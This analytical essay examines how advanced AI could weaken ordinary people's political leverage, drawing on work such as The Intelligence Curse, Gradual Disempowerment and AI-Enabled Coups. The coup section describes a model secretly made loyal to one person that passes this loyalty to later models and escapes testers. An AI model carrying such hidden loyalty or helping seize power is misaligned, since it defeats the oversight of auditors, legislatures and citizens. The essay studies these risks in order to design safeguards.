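Daron Acemoglu, who helped build the standard models of forced labor and of democracy, rejects the views that AI is useless and that everything will work out. In Lichtenberg's *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (2026), an August Fortune interview, he praises AI's progress in coding and mathematics but sees little evidence of wide adoption outside coding. He notes that customer service employment has barely changed and that AI users still have to do "a lot of detailed babysitting".

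AI needs less supervision than it used to. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) write in *How to Count AIs* that AI could already complete software tasks that take experts nearly five hours. Newer models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But employers have been slower to replace people than these abilities might suggest. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, finds hardly any sign of AI in American unemployment figures. Recent graduates now have a higher unemployment rate than workers in general, but that has been true since late 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released.

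The essay also reports a survey in which economists forecast unemployment of only 6 percent in 2030 even if AI advances rapidly. They were much less sure about 2050, for which their forecasts of the share of adults working or looking for work ranged from about 45 to 65 percent.

For now, governments still depend on workers for money. Taxes on employment brought in about 67 percent of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46 percent in Britain, according to Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any mental work a person can.)

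### The cotton gin as a warning

A post on an online forum uses the cotton gin as a warning about AI. It asks readers to imagine living in the American South in 1793 and caring most about how planters get their cotton cleaned. A machine that did the cleaning would look like an obvious improvement, yet slavery grew after the gin was introduced. The post concludes that any estimate of how much better life would be if AI did most jobs should include negative numbers in its range. It also repeats the story that Eli Whitney wanted to reduce slave labor, although he wrote to his father in 1793 about the fortune people expected him to make.

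Some readers replied that most people who worry about AI already worry about jobs, and that AI might kill everyone before unemployment became serious. Another thought it unfair to imagine a machine replacing manual work without considering how prices would then change and how people would respond.

The cotton gin made slavery more profitable because it cleaned cotton but could not pick it. AI that does only part of a job could have a similar effect, as translation software may in scam compounds. Advanced AI would also pick the cotton, keep the accounts and guard the fields, which makes it more like the mechanical cotton picker. Its owner would gain little by forcing anyone to work. The owner might still want people's land or obedience, and AI guards could make it easier to seize the land or force people to obey.

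### The Intelligence Curse and the comparison with oil

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of online essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares advanced AI to oil. It starts from the claim that powerful organizations look after ordinary people because those people bring in taxes or profits, or can threaten the organization's hold on power. For example, a state that depends on its citizens' output builds schools and courts, and a software company that needs good programmers may offer them perks such as laundry service.

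The history of forced labor is a problem for this claim. Mississippi planters needed workers badly, and they responded by buying people and whipping them. Being useful protects people only if they can refuse to work or go elsewhere, as a programmer can. Rich democracies, by contrast, spend heavily on retired people, although most no longer work. But retired people vote, so their treatment fits the part of the claim about keeping power.

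Drago and Laine then assume that AI and robots will do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people. A common objection is that customers will still want people for some jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine answer that parents may well want human teachers, but a government that gains nothing from educated workers has no reason to pay for schools. This is convincing for a dictatorship, but in a democracy parents could vote for the schools anyway.

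Drago and Laine compare the income from advanced AI to oil revenue. Because building advanced AI takes a lot of capital, they expect the income to go to a few AI companies, the owners of land, chips and power plants, and the governments that tax them. In the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5 percent of government revenue in 2022. By Drago and Laine's figures, Norway's government gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia's gets 75 percent. They suggest watching whether other countries' revenue starts to resemble that of these oil producers, which would be a useful test of their argument.

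AI may be harder to monopolize than oil because companies can train competing models, whereas nobody can copy an oilfield. If several companies sell equally good models, the price should fall toward the cost of running them, and customers will get most of the benefit. The rents would then go to the owners of whatever remained scarce, perhaps advanced chips or electricity. Drago and Laine expect several competing AI powers rather than one, so their argument holds only if high profits survive that competition or go to the owners of these scarce inputs.

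An AI company is also harder to tax, because it can move its profits abroad. Dorrell cites researchers at the International Monetary Fund who modeled a 15 percent tax on income from capital in Britain. In their model, the tax limited inequality, but households lost more than twice as much income as the government collected. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) describe taxes on wages becoming less important as AI takes over work, followed by taxes on consumption if AI systems use up a growing share of what the economy produces.

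A government that failed to tax AI would have little money for people who had lost their jobs. If it succeeded, it would have the money but would no longer depend on those people for revenue. In *Token Taxes*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) therefore want governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to help their citizens.

### What oil states do with their people

The last step in Drago and Laine's argument is that a government with enough income from AI would neglect its people. Not all oil states do this. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat in power from the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial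 Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109.

Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which led Oman's ruler to spend on welfare. The comparison also corrects Irwin and colleagues' claim that most people in Oman, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong about Oman and Saudi Arabia.

Drago and Laine reply that a ruler who buys off his people can go back to repressing them later, and that AI would help him find rebels early and defeat them with drones. The reply is reasonable, but it changes the argument. If the threat of revolt explains the difference between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, AI income would not make a ruler neglect his people unless AI also made revolt hopeless.

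Some critics doubt the resource curse itself. They point out that Norway and Congo, two of Drago and Laine's examples, differ in too many ways for comparing them to reveal much about oil, minerals or institutions. The statistical evidence supports the narrower claim that, since about 1980, oil has helped existing dictators stay in power. If AI income works the same way, it would be most dangerous in countries that are already dictatorships.

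Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, so its example is only limited reassurance for other democracies. It still gets about 70 percent of its revenue from other sources and needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, schools and army. No rich democracy has yet had a source of income that replaced both most of its workers and the taxes they paid.

### Gradual Disempowerment and the need for cooperation

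*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues more broadly that institutions serve people because people influence them, both deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and simply by being necessary. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and police officers, and a company needs workers and customers. Kulveit and colleagues think the second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

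Suppose a government that does not have to win elections faces a general strike for pension increases that would cost it 20 a year. It compares that cost with the revenue it would lose if people stayed home.

| | Government revenue | Lost if the strikers stay home | Cost of pensions | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do most work | 100 | 60 | 20 | Pay |
| AI does most work | 300 | 15 | 20 | Refuse |
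| AI does most work, but power technicians strike | 300 | 150 | 20 | Pay |

With AI, the government can afford the pensions more easily but has less reason to pay for them. The last row shows why workers' share of income is a poor measure of their power. If the data centers need a few thousand technicians to keep the electricity on, those technicians can still stop much of the economy. They might use that power to demand pensions for everyone, or the government might buy them off with good salaries.

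Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies and governments to rely less on people, even if nobody plans it. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster, and a country that automates slowly may fall behind its rivals. They think this could eventually leave even company and government leaders with little control.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, disagrees in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes. He argues that people would no longer earn wages but would still own the companies, land and machines. The income from AI would go to these owners, and if AI systems somehow earned money themselves, governments could tax it at more than 50 percent. He expects a small number of owners, executives and officials to end up with most of the power, but he sees no good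 reason why they would lose it too, unless the AI systems were working against them.

Davidson's objection seems right about the people at the top, who would have excellent advice and every reason to stay in control, but it is less reassuring for everyone else. Someone who loses her savings today can still get a job, but in an economy without wages she would have nothing to fall back on. Her property would also depend on courts and police who no longer needed her.

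Davidson also thinks people can deal with the problem as it develops, since it would develop gradually and AI could help them understand it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes the related criticism that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. Workers who expect to lose their jobs may well interrupt it. But the table suggests a reason not to wait, because a strike that would have cost the government 60 at the start might later cost it only 15.

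### Higher wages from a smaller share

People could also become richer as their share of the economy shrank. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, start from the identity

wage per hour = labor's share of output × output per hour.

If workers get 60 percent of an output of $50 an hour, the wage is $30. If automation cuts their share to 50 percent but raises output to $70, the wage rises to $35. Autor and Kausik estimate that labor's share is higher than the level that would maximize wages in all twelve industrialized countries they studied. They also estimate that the falling share contributed about 16 percent of U.S. real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

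This is good evidence against the assumption that automation must make workers poorer. But in their model, for any given amount of capital per worker, the wage falls to zero if labor's share does, so their estimates cannot show what would happen if AI did nearly everything. They also assume competition, and wages would fall if companies used market power to reduce labor's share.

Higher wages would not necessarily protect people's political power either. In the pension example, workers could earn more than before and still lose most of their power over the government. Autor and Kausik themselves warn that wealth could become concentrated enough to cause problems like those of the resource curse.

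### AI-Enabled Coups

In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. The head of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to drag lawmakers out of the chamber and that he had not carried out the order. The lawmakers voted to end martial law, which lasted about six hours.

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this kind of obstacle. They observe that nobody can seize a country alone. A leader needs soldiers to hold buildings and officials to keep the government running, and any of them may refuse. If AI systems could do this work, the leader would need far fewer people to agree.

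Military robots also need people. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, a forum post that shares many of these worries, notes that autonomous forces would still require supply chains, maintenance and organization. But unlike a soldier at the door of the parliament, who knows what he is doing and can stop, a mechanic who services drones at a distant base may not learn about a coup until it is over.

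Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar next argue that the AI systems would obey the people carrying out the coup. A head of state could openly order systems that were loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could also secretly make a model loyal to himself, and the model might pass that loyalty on to later models it helped build. Armies and legislators would have reasons to object to openly loyal systems, which would put them at the leader's mercy too. Secret loyalty would work only if testers failed to find it, and they would be more likely to miss it if AI did most of the testing.

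In another scenario, a group with much better AI than anyone else uses it to plan, hack or develop weapons. This works only if the group's lead lasts long enough to matter and its rivals cannot use their own AI to defend themselves.

A coup of this kind could happen before mass unemployment, because it requires only that AI replace soldiers and officials in a few important positions. Replacing every nurse, electrician and truck driver would take longer. The argument therefore depends less than The Intelligence Curse does on how quickly businesses adopt AI, and more on what armies buy and who controls it.

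### Whether AI would make rulers less secure

AI could also endanger a ruler who relies on it. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) points out that AI increases a state's capacity while making its leaders dependent on the systems and the companies that supply them. Unlike human soldiers, who can each decide whether to obey an order, thousands of copies of the same model would probably all respond the same way, so a rival who found one flaw or stole one set of passwords might take over the whole force.

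The legal scholar Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that authoritarian states are as vulnerable as democracies to losing control of AI. He thinks that autonomous systems act in ways the law cannot classify as legal or illegal, while governments keep building them into their basic functions. The legal part of this argument has less force in a dictatorship, where the ruler does not need a court's permission to shut down a data center. But he may still be unable to switch the system off if his tax office and police depend on it.

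A ruler's insecurity does not necessarily make his subjects freer. A general who took over a dictator's AI police would have the same power over everyone else. A fearful ruler might also spend more on surveillance. The danger from a ruler's own AI systems would weaken coercion only if it led him to keep more people involved in enforcement, and those people were willing to refuse orders.

### Open models and competition

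Drago and Laine compare bronze and iron weapons to explain how technology can concentrate or spread power. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots could fight with it, and power became more centralized. Iron was common enough to arm whole armies of foot soldiers, and economic inequality fell. They take the example from *Anarchy as Architect* (MacInnes and colleagues, 2024), which argues that states must adopt whatever kind of society lets them survive against other states.

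AI has something in common with both metals. It is like iron in that companies publish models that anyone can download and change, so a journalist or opposition party can use one to search government records or answer propaganda. But a person with one computer can run perhaps one good model, while a government with a million advanced chips can run an enormous number of copies. If the outcome depends on the number of copies, the chips matter more than access to the model.

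Competition between AI companies would help customers and make it harder for any one company to dictate terms to a government. Competition between countries, however, may concentrate power within each of them. If rival countries automate their armies and government offices, a government has more reason to do the same, even if this leaves its citizens with less influence. Even with ten AI powers, billions of people could therefore have no say in how these powerful governments rule.

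### Whether voters would act in time

Voters in democracies can remove a government even if they are not productive. They could tax AI, slow it down or require companies to keep people in certain jobs. Workers have already secured some limits on automation without new laws. Dorrell describes how American dockworkers won protections against fully automated equipment by going on strike, and how Hollywood screenwriters won limits on AI in scriptwriting in 2023 after a strike of nearly five months.

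*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that a serious political backlash had not begun by May 2026. In an April Fox News poll, at most 1 percent of Americans named AI as the most important issue. The essay predicts a backlash if unemployment rises by two percentage points and people blame AI, though it presents that threshold as a guess. In the past, the president's party has lost about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment, so a two-point rise could have changed the result of the 2024 election. By August, Lichtenberg was describing AI anxiety as a major issue in the midterm campaign.

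A backlash would probably come while voters still had leverage, since most people would still be working when unemployment had risen by two points. Slow change might be more dangerous, because if companies stopped hiring rather than laid people off, and incomes kept rising, voters might never feel in any single year that they had to act. Companies that profit from AI would also have more money to influence politicians. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* finds that AI's need for capital has already increased the technology industry's interest in influencing its regulators.

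Acemoglu thinks liberal democracy could not survive if 50 to 70 percent of people lost their jobs and felt dispensable. He wants governments to prevent this by supporting "pro-worker AI", tools that make workers more effective. One way is to change taxes that favor machines. By his estimate, taxes add about 25 percent to the cost of labor for American employers but only about 5 percent to the cost of software and equipment.

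AI that keeps human labor valuable would preserve workers' power to strike, but it would also keep forced labor profitable. Such pro-worker AI is therefore a good protection where people can quit, but less so where they can't. In a North Korean software team, for example, the state takes most of what a more productive worker earns.

### Wide ownership of AI

If everyone owned part of the AI economy, people would have an income that did not depend on a job. This would improve their outside option, making it easier to refuse an employer or an official. They could own shares themselves or receive payments from a public fund. Norway's oil fund, for example, is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, according to Drago and Laine.

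A public fund gives people less security than shares in their own names, because the government controls the payments. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half during a budget crisis, and the state's supreme court later upheld the cut. Alaskans could vote against him, but a dictator could use such a fund to control people by withholding payments only from those who protested.

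Arbel and colleagues propose that AI agents operate through a new kind of company that must have identifiable human owners. The main purpose is to hold someone responsible when AI causes harm. The proposal would also make it clear who receives the income from AI, but the basic idea doesn't prevent a few people from owning most of these companies.

Owning computing power would give people access to AI as well as an income. A city or a union with its own data center could keep running AI that the national government disliked. But the data center would need electricity and chips, so a hostile government might be able to shut it down without confiscating anything.

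### Taxes and transfers

Irwin and colleagues favor a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI models at the point of sale. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and companies often charge by the token. A 20 percent tax on $1,000 worth of tokens raises $200. The government does not have to decide what counts as a robot or which worker it replaced. *Token Taxes* adds that governments could enforce the tax through existing systems for overseeing computing power.

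Taxing sales also gives an AI company less reason to move its profits abroad, since its customers stay where they are. But a company that ran its own model would not buy tokens from anyone, so the government would need another way to tax it.

Taxes and transfers replace lost wages but not workers' power to withhold work. A government has to keep choosing to make the payments, and it will do so more reliably if recipients can vote it out. The essay on jobless prosperity doubts that AI companies can design such a system in advance. OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund, a robot tax and a 32-hour week, and Anthropic has floated wealth funds and taxes on computing power. The essay argues that lasting bargains come from conflict between groups with real power, as the New Deal did, and that people will see these proposals as a settlement offer from the companies that caused the problem.

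That argument may be too pessimistic about acting early, because a tax or fund that already exists when displacement begins gives voters something specific to defend. But the argument is a fair warning against relying on the companies' generosity, especially if their proposals would cost them little until much later.

### Legal limits on surveillance

Limits on surveillance make coercion harder. If the law stops police from combining tax, phone and camera records, a ruler who wants to find every organizer of a protest must first build a system to combine them, which takes time and requires people who might object. Limits on what governments collect would probably last longer than limits on how they use it, because a new ruler can quickly change the rules for a database but cannot search records that nobody kept.

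*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* reports that most American state bills about AI and labor restrict how employers use AI to monitor workers or to make automated decisions, such as firing them. These laws may protect employees from their bosses, but they do little to restrict the police. They also depend on courts that can enforce them against the government, so they protect people best before anyone has seized power.

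### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers and governments to build systems that refuse to help with a coup. This would restore the possibility of refusal that is lost when AI replaces soldiers and officials. The protection could be stronger than human conscience in one respect, because every copy of a well-trained model would refuse, including copies that a leader picked for their loyalty.

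The South Korean commander knew he was looking at a parliament. An AI system might have only the information its operators gave it, and they could describe the lawmakers as terrorists. It would need an independent source, and someone would have to decide in advance what counts as unlawful when courts and presidents disagree. A model that refused too easily could also stop an army from carrying out lawful orders during a real attack.

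A ruler could try to retrain the system or replace it with one that obeyed. The safeguard works only if no single person can change the model, for example because the military, the legislature and an outside auditor all have to approve changes. Auditors would also have to look for secret loyalties in the model. In an interview with Qureshi, Hadshar supports giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems. A legislature with its own systems could check what the president's were doing, if it had the computing power to run them and people who still reported to it.
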